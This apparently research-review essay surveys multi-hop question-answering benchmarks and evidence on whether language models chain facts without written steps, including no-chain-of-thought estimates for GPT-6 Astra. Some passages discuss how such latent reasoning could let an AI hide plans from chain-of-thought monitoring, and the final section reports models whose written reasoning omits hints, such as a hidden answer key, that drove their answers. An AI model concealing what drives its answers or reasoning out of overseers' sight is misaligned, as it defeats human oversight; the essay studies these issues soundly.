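The single-hop questions came from five collections based on Wikipedia, each with a paragraph that contains the answer. The group first removed questions that none of five trained models could answer even partly, since these were probably errors. It then looked for pairs in which the answer to one question was a named entity that appeared in the other, as "Belfast" does here. Three automatic checks confirmed that the name referred to the same thing in both.

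The main filter came next. Like shortcut baselines, it used models that were given only part of the input. One model tried to answer the first question of each pair without its paragraph, and the group dropped the question if the model usually succeeded. Another was given the second question with the bridge entity blanked out, such as "What is the unit of currency in ___?", along with the right paragraph and nine similar ones. If it could still find the answer, the group dropped that question too, because answering it didn't depend on the first question. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed the filter, compared with 74.5% of the first.

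The group joined the surviving pairs into chains and branching structures of two to four hops. It split them so that no test question shared a single-hop question, an answer or a supporting paragraph with the training set. Each question came with 20 paragraphs, including distractors drawn from paragraphs that supported other single-hop questions in the pool. Crowd workers then combined the single-hop questions in each structure into one natural question and discarded the 8% of cases where a linking name referred to two different things. Finally, the group made an unanswerable version of every question, with the same wording but no paragraph containing the answer to one of its hops.

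Each of these measures works against a different shortcut:

| Shortcut | How it would work on the Billy Giles question | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping to the last hop | Find the only currency in the paragraphs | The filter that blanks out the bridge entity |
| Stored knowledge | Remember where Giles died | The filter that withholds the first paragraph |
| Memorised training questions | Recall that a question about Northern Ireland's currency had the answer "pound sterling" | A test set that shares no parts with the training set |
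| Recognising typical evidence | Pick out the relevant paragraphs without reading the question | Distractors that are evidence for other questions |
| Answering regardless | Name a currency even if no paragraph gives the place of death | The unanswerable twin |

Trivedi and colleagues tested the main measures by leaving them out. A model that could use only one paragraph scored 32 on the finished benchmark, 59 without the partial-input filters, and 85 when the questions were divided randomly into training and test sets. With the random division, even a model that never saw the question scored 69.5, compared with 3.4 on the finished benchmark. Dividing the questions carefully therefore mattered even more than the filters. Ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs also made poor distractors, because a model that hadn't seen the question could still identify the relevant paragraphs with an F1 of 66. With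 MuSiQue's own distractors, it scored 0.

Some shortcuts remained. The best model in the same comparison scored only 50, so the one-paragraph model earned almost two thirds as much without combining information from different paragraphs. When the group repeated the filtering with models trained on the finished benchmark, about a fifth of the last hops still failed the filter because these models could often answer them with the bridge entity blanked out. The unanswerable twins were much more effective at blocking shortcuts. When a model had to handle both twins correctly to get credit, the one-paragraph model scored 2.3 and the best model 34.8.

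MuSiQue is still in use. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) evaluates models on all 2,417 answerable validation questions, 405 of which have four hops. But these questions have been public since 2021, so models may have seen them in training despite the careful division of the data.

### Chains that lead to the wrong answer

The models in these early experiments had trained on thousands of questions from the benchmark they were taking. Language models like GPT-4 can answer such questions without that training, so they may not have learned the benchmark's shortcuts. Results from an older attack support this. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019) describes removing a shortcut in HotpotQA by adding documents that offer a similar but wrong answer. These documents had misled earlier models, but Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*,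 found that they did not hurt the performance of three language models, Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral.

Bhuiya and colleagues suspected that the documents were too easy to dismiss because they didn't connect to anything, so they built complete false chains. They split a question into its two hops, changed a detail in one and had GPT-4 write a pair of paragraphs that answered the altered version. One question asks for the capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played their home games. The researchers changed "home" to "playoff". One new paragraph places the playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and another gives that arena 4,500 seats. Neither contradicts the real documents, and a careful reader can tell that they answer a different question. In a user study, people had no difficulty finding the right answers.

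Replacing ordinary distractors with false paragraphs lowered F1 from 68 to 53 for Llama-2-70B and from 77 to 53 for GPT-3.5. With four false paragraphs instead of two, GPT-3.5 lost 45% of its score. GPT-4 lost 14 points under the hardest conditions.

These losses do not quite show that the models skipped a hop. In another example, the question concerns a 2003 remake of a 1983 game by Bally Midway. GPT-4 named Jonathan Fields, who in the false paragraphs had remade a 1983 game by Atari. To get from the question to Fields, a model would normally have to link two documents through the name of the Atari game. If GPT-4 did that, it chained the facts but failed to check the first one against the question. GPT-3.5 lost slightly more when the false paragraphs did not form a chain, so the similar wording alone may have caused its losses.

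These models are all old now. Newer experiments have tested whether models fail because they overlook a relevant document or because they can't combine the documents they have noticed.

### The weakest link

In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave models 18 documents, two of them relevant, and varied the positions of those two. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and later one with 32 billion. The distance between the two relevant documents made little difference when both were in the same block of six neighbouring documents, but moving both to another block could make a large difference. Ministral-8B's score on MuSiQue fell by almost 15 percentage points when the two documents were moved from the first block to the last.

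When the two documents were in different blocks, accuracy was close to that of the worse block. Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of MuSiQue questions correctly with both documents in the first block and 18.7% with both in the middle. With one in each, it answered 21.5% correctly, below the 24.2% average of those two scores. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest-link effect. The effect was weaker for the larger Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 35.7%, 28.2% and 30.1% in the same three conditions.

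To find the cause, the researchers told the models which two documents to use. When those documents were in the last block, this raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points. The researchers conclude that models mostly fail at recognising the evidence rather than at combining it, but they admit that the instruction also makes the task easier by reducing 18 candidates to two.

Knowing which documents are relevant may reveal even more when the question requires a chain of inferences. One question is which county contains the birthplace of the racing driver Lloyd Dane. The relevant documents are one on Dane, who came from Eldon, Missouri, and one on Eldon, which is in Miller County. A model that knows the document on Eldon is relevant already has the result of the first hop. Some of the improvement could therefore come from skipping an inference rather than from noticing a document.

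Recognition also does not seem to be the whole problem, because most of the models made many errors even without distractors. Given only the two relevant documents, they got no more than about 45% of two-hop MuSiQue questions right. Exact matching accounts for some of these errors, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that more lenient scoring would add only 8 to 15 points.

Written reasoning helped with the distractors. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B did at least as well among 18 documents as with only the relevant two. This seems to hold for NeoQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about invented news events. In many of its questions, a model can find the two facts separately. On MuSiQue's chains, the distractors still lowered the model's accuracy somewhat, and telling it where to look added 2.6 to 5.3 points. Thinking took about six times as many tokens on NeoQA. The result is promising, but it comes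 from one small model, and the researchers tested no model with 70 billion weights or more.

### Questions that don't describe the route

The wording of a HotpotQA or MuSiQue question gives the steps needed to answer it. For "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", the solver has to find where Giles died and then which currency is used there. Following these steps takes inference, but working them out takes more, and the questions people ask in real life rarely include them.

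Benchmark makers had already begun to hide the plan. *ConRAG* (2026) describes a type of question in the 2020 benchmark 2WikiMultiHopQA that merges two relations into one. For example, a question might ask for someone's paternal grandfather instead of their father's father, so the wording doesn't mention the person in between.

*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebDetective, a benchmark for agents that search a modified copy of Wikipedia. The paper distinguishes two kinds of hint that a question can contain. One is the path to the answer, as in "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" The other is a list of attributes that only the answer has, such as being a former footballer who presents a show on a certain radio station, which turns the task into filtering candidates. WebDetective's questions contain neither, as in "Who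 is the father of Kane Cornes?"

The agent can't go directly to the answer, because the researchers hid names in their copy of Wikipedia so that it could discover each person only through the previous page in the chain. The agent has to learn that Kane has a brother, Chad, that Chad's stepmother is Nicole Cornes, and that her husband is Graham Cornes. It also has to realise that these facts bear on the question. Even then, the conclusion is reasonable but not certain, since brothers can have different fathers and a stepmother can remarry.

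To choose questions, Song and colleagues took pairs of Wikipedia entities, removed the link between them and searched for the shortest other route. They kept a question only if the language model Qwen3-235B failed it without any evidence, answered it correctly with all the evidence, and failed it whenever one sentence was missing. The last check removes questions with an unnecessary hop, as MuSiQue's filters do. After human checks, 200 questions remained.

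The best of 25 models, o3-Pro, answered 56% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 50.5%. The benchmark also records whether an agent had the facts it needed, either from the pages it visited or from memory when asked separately. GPT-5 had them for 79% of the questions. Qwen3-235B with thinking on had them for 72.5% but answered only 21.5% correctly. Many errors therefore came after the search had succeeded. On average, models more often failed to use facts they could recall in isolation than were distracted by irrelevant pages.

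Song and colleagues raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 20% to 25% with a system that stored evidence in a structured memory, checked each proposed answer against it, and explored several search paths in parallel. The models in the comparison are several generations behind the current leaders, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The gap between finding evidence and using it is still worth measuring in newer models.

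### Stored knowledge and failed searches

A filter that removes questions answerable from stored knowledge only works for models that know no more than the one used to build it. MuSiQue's filters relied on Longformer, a model from 2020. A current language model almost certainly knows that Belfast is in Northern Ireland and that people there pay in pounds, so it would need to read a document for only one hop of the three-hop question about Billy Giles.

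Stored knowledge also makes the test for disconnected reasoning ambiguous. When Bhuiya and colleagues left out the paragraph that supplied the bridge entity, Llama-2-13B still scored 44, compared with 69 on ordinary questions. They took this as evidence of shortcuts, but the model might have recalled the missing fact from memory and combined it properly with the remaining paragraph, which would be multi-hop reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues had warned in 2020 that their probe would penalise such a model unfairly.

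A common control is to remove all the documents. When Zhang and colleagues did this, accuracy on MuSiQue fell to nearly zero, which makes it unlikely that the models were simply reciting answers from memory. But they report that most models called the question unanswerable, and a model that does so without documents may still fill in one missing link from memory when it has the rest. Invented facts, like those in NeoQA, are a stronger safeguard.

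In WebDetective, GPT-OSS-120B answered 24% of the questions correctly, although by the benchmark's count it had sufficient knowledge for only 16%. Some of its correct answers must have been guesses, or have come from knowledge that the separate questions about missing facts did not detect.

Failed searches can have the opposite effect, making a model look worse at reasoning than it is. In one version of HotpotQA, the model must find the relevant paragraphs among more than five million. The original baseline's score fell from 58 to 34 on this version, and Yang and colleagues mostly blamed the search software, which found only 56% of the relevant paragraphs in its top ten results. The scores by question type support this explanation. They fell from 59 to 30 on questions with a bridge entity, but only from 55 to 51 on comparisons, which usually name both things to look up.

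The usual way to separate search failures from reasoning failures is to give the model the relevant documents and see whether it succeeds. When a question needs a chain of documents, this removes part of what the question tests. The question about the Lomako reserve never mentions bonobos, so a search using its wording is unlikely to find the paragraph with the animal's former name. An agent has to read about the reserve, infer that the animal is the bonobo and search for bonobos. If the paragraph is missing from the log, the search engine may be poor or the agent may never have made the inference.

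## Chaining facts without writing down the steps

A model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" can use a chain of thought to write "John Lennon" first, then answer the easier question of whom Lennon married. If the model must answer immediately, it has to get from the song to Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono by latent reasoning, using only stored knowledge and no written steps.

If a model answers a question that requires combining facts without writing down the steps, and no shortcut explains the success, it can connect facts as well as store them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) also gives a safety reason for testing this. Developers can check an AI agent's written reasoning for harmful plans, but this works only if the agent needs to write its plans down. A model that couldn't combine even two facts silently would probably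 have to do its complicated planning in writing.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) also mentions a practical reason. A developer who corrects one fact in a model also corrects every two-hop answer that depends on it if the model works out those answers from single facts, but not if the model has stored them separately.

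### The compositionality gap

To separate missing knowledge from a failure to combine facts, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022. It counts only the questions for which the model knows both facts:

gap = (both facts known, two-hop answer wrong) / (both facts known)

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 two-hop questions and also asks for each fact separately. The model knows both facts for 60 of the questions but answers only 24 of those 60 correctly. It gets the other 36 wrong, so the gap is 36/60, or 60%. If the model also guesses 6 of the remaining 40 correctly, its overall accuracy is 30%, but that figure does little to explain why it failed.

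Some researchers use the same name for the difference between two success rates. In *AgentCoMa* (2025), each question combines a commonsense step with an arithmetic step. On average, models solved both steps separately in 80% of cases but solved the combined question in only 51%, a reported gap of 29 points. In about three quarters of the failures, the model had solved both steps separately, so the formula above would give roughly 46% instead. The reported gap was as large for reasoning models as for others, while people without special expertise had almost none.

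Grading errors can inflate the gap, because when the software rejects a correct combined answer, the model appears to have failed to combine the steps. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) examined mathematics problems whose intermediate steps the models could solve. Depending on the model, 33–48% of problem families showed a gap, falling to 24–37% after cases with suspected grading errors were excluded.

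### Facts that never met in training

Shortcuts, by contrast, hide the gap. To name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model should recall 1984 and then the United States. But it could also output "United States" because many texts mention Johansson and that country together, or because that is a likely answer to any question about a host country. Yang and colleagues checked the questions from Press's group against a public training corpus and found that for 85% of them, the person and the answer appeared together in at least one document.

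The researchers built their own benchmark, SOCRATES, to try to block both routes. They joined pairs of facts from the public database Wikidata into about 100,000 test cases, avoiding cases in which the bridge entity could be guessed from a name, as the country of the University of Washington can be. They then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and removed every case whose first entity and answer appeared in the same document, which left only 7,232 cases. They used these corpora as a substitute for the real training data, which most developers keep secret.

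To filter out guesses, the researchers also replace "Scarlett Johansson" with "the person" and ask again. If the model still outputs "United States", they drop the question for that model. They also drop answers such as "1984, United States", because these write down the bridge entity. From the rest they calculate latent composability, the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly when it gets both individual facts right. Apart from the exclusions, this is 100% minus the compositionality gap.

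The two best of 41 models did very well on one kind of question and very badly on another:

| Model | All questions | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall scores are low mostly because about 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge entity. Only 166 have a country, so the high scores for countries are based on few cases. When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, it answered 92.8% of all questions correctly, and the type of bridge entity made much less difference.

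The researchers suspect that training text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined. Their filter drops a question if a university and its country's anthem appear in the same document, but the training data may still contain many other chains that run through that country. Few texts connect a person's birth year to that year's Nobel laureate in literature. If this explanation is right, the model is still using latent reasoning when it links facts through a country, but its success depends on having been trained on similar combinations.

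The study's clearest evidence comes from a weaker model, OLMo 7B. Its developers published its training data in order, so the researchers could confirm that the first entity and the answer had never appeared together. Of the 110 questions for which OLMo had learned both facts, it answered 13 correctly at some point in training. In 12 of these, it learned the single facts before the combined answer, as would be expected if it was combining them.

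### Teaching a model new facts

Another way to prevent shortcuts is to use invented facts. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on statements about fictional people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question is where Russ's spouse was born.

There were 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models the skill. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, each in 30 different wordings. The models learned these facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

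The researchers considered whether the facts were stored in the wrong layers. A forward pass goes through the layers in order, so if the layers that store Hay's birthplace come before those that identify Hay as Russ's wife, the model has already passed the birthplace by the time it identifies Hay. If facts were scattered evenly across the layers, this would affect about half the questions, and accuracy should still be around 50%. The researchers forced Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, but this didn't help. Neither did training the model to represent the bridge entity internally.

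Putting both facts in the same training document raised accuracy above zero. This is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems, because when Russ and Showing appear in the same document, a model can learn to associate them directly, without using Hay.

The most informative result came from mixing invented and natural facts. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the invented fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had learned the natural fact, who created Scala, in its original training. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the natural one about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written steps. It could hardly succeed without the natural fact, so it combined the two in roughly 30% of the cases where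 it could recall both.

Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning. Names can give small hints. Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, for example, and Virtanen is a Finnish surname, but nothing in her name suggests Scala. It's harder to explain why chaining two invented facts failed. The researchers suggest that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to output "Hay" in a form that the next lookup can't use as an input. They admit it's surprising that the mixed case works.

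### Natural facts in newer models

The best models in these experiments date from 2024. In January 2026, models scored much higher on a new set of questions about natural facts. Each chain starts with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a famous person's age at death or a state's number of US House seats. The next hop uses that number to select something unrelated. For example, which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death? Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. In longer chains, the number selects an award winner or a US state, and the model must then give the winner's birthday or the state's motto.

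This design makes guessing difficult because each template has many possible answers, and a model that always gave the most likely one would score below 5%. The links are also so arbitrary that few texts are likely to contain the whole chain. The tester avoided hops that a model can treat as another name for the answer, such as "17th US president" for Andrew Johnson, because they make a two-hop question only slightly harder than a one-hop question.

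| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. If Gemini 3 Pro made independent errors at each hop, its 60% accuracy on two hops would imply about 77% per hop, and so 46% on three hops and 36% on four. Its actual accuracy fell faster than that. The calculation is rough because the hops are not equally difficult, but it suggests that something besides errors on individual facts limits performance on longer chains.

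A variant of the test supports the same conclusion. When asked to add two numbers, such as uranium's atomic number and the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro got 89% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 86%. A model can retrieve both numbers at once, since neither depends on the other. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, their scores fell to 36% and 7%.

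The higher scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro depend on filler, a sequence of numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. The filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, though it adds no layers and contains no information about the answer. Scores without written steps therefore depend on the prompt, and testing a model with the question alone may underestimate its ability.

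Users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the tester supplied the start of its answer and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some hidden reasoning still went unreported and made the Gemini scores too high. Scores also depend on which facts are chosen. Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52% with better-known facts.

### A ladder of questions for GPT-6 Astra

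OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can follow longer chains. One group of questions written for it starts from a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. The answer is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname.

In the easiest version, the question names the city, Belgrade. Its airport is named after Nikola Tesla, "Tesla" has five letters, and the element with atomic number 5 is boron. Each harder version replaces the starting point with a description, which adds a hop at the beginning.

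| Starting point | Extra fact needed | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | none | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | Belgrade is its farthest-downstream capital | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | The longest river through Ulm is the Danube | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein's birthplace | Einstein was born in Ulm | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra's accuracy fell as the chain got longer, so it must have been using the starting point at least some of the time. A model that ignored the geography and guessed Tesla, a likely answer for any inventor with an airport, would have done equally well on all four versions. Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the last drop in accuracy seems to be due more to the length of the chain than to difficulty recalling that fact.

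With 50 attempts each, the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be luck, and 4 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. Repeating one question also measures only the model's consistency on that question, not how it would do on other chains of the same length. The test had 24 handmade prompts and no error bars, and the ladder was among the examples chosen as especially instructive. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, and the software reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 attempts per model. This is good evidence that Astra can combine more facts than its predecessor without writing down the steps, but it doesn't establish an exact number of hops.

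### Time horizons without a chain of thought

More systematic measurements also show a large improvement. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 37 benchmarks ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). On one of them, a lookup task with 1,000 questions and chains of up to ten hops, Astra scored 100% and the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The word "lookup" suggests that the prompt supplies the links. If so, the task is much easier than following ten hops through stored knowledge. In the January 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.5 followed two and three hops perfectly when the prompt contained a table for each hop and the tester repeated the material.

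A time horizon combines results from different tasks. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a person, measure how often the model succeeds, and fit a curve that relates success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. For GPT-5.5 without written steps, it was about 3 minutes. The estimate for Astra is between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Before Astra, the same group's median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

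Astra's figure of about 19 minutes depends heavily on an assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few difficult tasks to determine the curve, and a fit to the real benchmarks alone gave 2.5 hours. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes. A reader objected that Astra might well succeed on some tasks that long. On the individual benchmarks that still gave a usable estimate, the horizon ranged from 15 seconds for a number puzzle to 2.6 hours for a monitoring task, with a median of 2 to 3 minutes.

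The same post cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes, which is based on mathematics alone. The agreement supports the estimate for mathematics, but horizons vary so widely between tasks that no single one describes what Astra can do without writing down the steps. A time horizon also isn't a count of hops, because a task can take a person a long time for many other reasons.

### Small models trained under control

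Researchers who train a model from scratch can decide exactly which facts and combinations it sees. In these conditions, two-hop reasoning has proved surprisingly hard for models to learn.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and details such as a birthday. The training text gave every person's details separately, but it included combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for only some of the people. The model reached 76% accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people. For the rest, it answered single-fact questions with up to 97% accuracy but two-hop questions with only 1–2%. None of the nine ways of presenting the combined facts improved two-hop accuracy for this second group.

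Accuracy also depended on how the combined facts were worded. Even for the first group, it stayed at 2% when the sentences named the friend before giving the birthday, but it rose to 54% when they left the friend unnamed. This may be because a model doesn't need to learn to find the bridge entity internally when the sentence names it.

In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used an even simpler world of 1,000 entities in two separate groups. They trained their models on single facts about both groups but on two-hop sentences about only one. On two-hop questions about the other group, an ordinary model never got more than 1.2% right. These models had at most 6.6 million weights, so the result is better evidence of what this kind of training favours than of what large models can do.

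Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, worked at a much larger scale, using 64 training runs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on at least a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Here the facts were in the prompt. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three more each said that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and the question asked for the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. Only the 8-billion-weight transformers, the standard type of language model, clearly beat this. They scored about 50%, which is what a model would get by solving a quarter of the questions and guessing the rest. Most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

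All these models could recall a birth year when the prompt stated it directly and contained no unrelated text, so they had no trouble with the format. *Composition Collapse* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. With the facts in the prompt, it failed 88.9% of the combined questions whose parts it had all answered correctly.

### What might explain the difference

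The evidence is mixed on whether newer models succeed because they are larger, though that is the simplest explanation. In the experiment by Karmim and colleagues, a model with 774 million weights did no better on the unpractised people than one with 124 million. SOCRATES found only small gains from size within each family of models. Claude Opus 4 also beat the newer Opus 4.5 on natural facts, so latent reasoning doesn't always improve as models get better overall. These results don't rule out an effect of size that appears only in models far larger than those in the controlled experiments.

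The training data explains more of the results, especially if it matters whether a model has already seen the bridge entity link two facts. Hay never did so in the training data of Balesni and colleagues, and the models failed. Scala had surely done so many times in Llama's original training, and the model sometimes succeeded even though the person was new. Countries also link facts more often than birth years do. This account fits both experiments with invented worlds as well. If it is right, latent reasoning is real but limited to entities that the training text has already connected in many ways.

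If models need examples of combined facts, learning long chains should take a lot of data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models on chains of two to four hops. The amount of data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Introducing the material in a planned order reduced this data requirement but didn't eliminate it. On this evidence, Astra's longer chains would require a very large range of examples or a more efficient way of learning.

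A looped transformer might be better at chaining facts without writing down the steps. In an ordinary transformer each layer has its own weights, so a fact that serves as the first hop in one question and the second in another may need two copies, in an early layer and a later one. A looped transformer sends its results through the same layers again, so a single copy can serve for either hop. According to press reports, OpenAI's Astra model has this design, also known as recurrent depth. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) describes fears that this design will make models' reasoning more opaque.

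Looping alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Zhang and Chen's basic looped model failed like the ordinary one. They then built three versions that passed the bridge entity to the second loop in the same form as an input word. When trained to predict only the answers, two of the three answered the difficult questions almost perfectly. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, the best version reached 78% on average and then got worse, even though it could still recall both facts. So the form of the bridge entity matters, as Balesni and colleagues suspected, and so does the training objective.

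It is also uncertain how much looping Astra does. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the accounts of its architecture as rumours. According to the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that the depth of computation in current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Even doubling the depth could help if the second pass gives the model another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers. But Astra differs from its predecessors in more than architecture, and its training data is secret. Teaching it pairs of invented facts, as Balesni and colleagues did with GPT-4o, would show whether it can combine two facts through a bridge entity that has never linked any facts before.

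## Checking the intermediate steps, written and internal

Even a test with invented facts checks only a model's answers. To study how the model reached an answer, researchers can examine the steps it writes down and the states its layers compute.

### Scoring each step of a chain

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides 967 four-hop questions, each with its sub-questions and their answers. One question is which political party in the country of *Candida*'s author was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of ways to pick a committee of three from seven people.

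1. Who wrote *Candida*? Bernard Shaw.
2. Which country was Shaw a citizen of? Ireland.
3. How many committees of three can seven people form? 35.
4. Which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968? Fine Gael.

Every question has at least one hop that needs mathematics, like the third hop here. The group extended two-hop questions from MuSiQue with facts from Wikidata, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the new parts. Ten annotators spent about 300 hours checking and correcting the chains.

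With four options per question, GPT-5.4 got 49% right when it answered at once and 71% when it wrote out its steps. The group also asked it the sub-questions one at a time, supplying the answers to the earlier ones:

| GPT-5.4 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 85.6% | 87.0% | 84.8% | 66.1% |
| With written steps | 93.8% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 79.6% |

Based on the top row, GPT-5.4 would complete about 42% of chains if errors at each step were independent. It answered 49% of the full questions correctly, and lucky guesses could account for the difference.

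Gu and colleagues attribute the low scores on step 4 to the difficulty of combining several facts, but the last sub-question may itself be harder. In the example, it requires a subtraction and the founding date of an Irish party, while step 2 requires only a well-known fact. Mistakes carried over from earlier steps explain little of the error, since the average error rate at step 4 rose by only 4.7 points, to 33%, when the group passed on the models' own answers instead of the correct ones.

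The sub-questions also reveal a compositionality gap. When models had answered all four sub-questions correctly, they still got only about 60% of the full questions right if they had to answer at once. Writing out the steps raised accuracy on these questions by 21.9 points, but didn't help when a model had failed three of the four sub-questions. Writing helps a model combine facts but can't supply missing ones, a limit the group calls a knowledge floor.

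Step scores don't show how the model answered the full question, because each sub-question is asked separately. A model may correctly answer that Shaw wrote *Candida* and still pick Fine Gael on the full question because it's a familiar Irish party. The chain of thought for the full question seems to be better evidence, but only if the written steps contributed to the answer.

### Training models on the wrong steps

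Subbarao Kambhampati's group, which is sceptical of reasoning models, tested whether written steps have to make sense to help. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each path in the training text came after a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored the maze. A program can replay such a record and flag any illegal step, which isn't possible with the pages of meandering English that DeepSeek-R1 produces.

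A model trained only on solutions solved 10% of new mazes, and one also trained on records of the search through each maze solved 79.9%. The researchers trained a third model on shuffled records, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different one. This model solved 83.3%, although none of the records it wrote was valid for the maze it was solving. On one unfamiliar type of maze, a model trained on shuffled records solved 95.4%, while its counterpart trained on correct records solved 62.1%. Further training that rewarded correct solutions improved the models' accuracy but did not make the shuffled model's records valid.

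The shuffled records may have helped by giving the model more forward passes before it had to answer, as the filler numbers did for Gemini 3 Pro. They can't have helped by supplying information about the maze. Consistency also seems to matter. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when a few shuffled records were mixed into the correct ones, then recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%.

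This is good evidence that steps can be useful without making sense to a reader, but weaker evidence that models trained on correct steps ignore them. Shuffled records don't match the maze, so a model trained only on them has to find the path some other way. The model trained on correct records wrote a fully valid record for 97.7% of the mazes it solved. On mazes harder than those in training, a similar model wrote a valid record for only about half of the mazes it solved. This standard is strict, however, because a single illegal step invalidates a record thousands of tokens long.

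*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) found a similar disconnect between steps and answers in questions about documents. The researchers fine-tuned small models on correct answers preceded by deliberately wrong steps. When asked where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was also employed by Haigazian University, one of these models cited a job at an air force college years earlier, but still gave the correct answer, the History Museum of Armenia. Wrong steps in training did not necessarily reduce accuracy, and correct steps led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems.

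Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues accept that intermediate text improves performance. In *Position* (2025), they object to treating that text as showing how the model reasons. They make an exception for tool calls, such as web searches, because these have effects outside the model. The experiments give reason not to assume that a sensible chain explains the answer. They don't rule out that some chains do, since the models were small and the researchers had trained some of them on nonsense.

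### Hints that the written steps leave out

Written reasoning is faithful if it reports the factors that determined the answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Young (2026) repeated the tests on other models in *Lie to Me*, which describes six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. If a model answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

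When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning included the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that included it, so a detailed explanation was not necessarily complete. When Anthropic used training that made the models rely more on hints, their reasoning included the hints in under 2% of cases.

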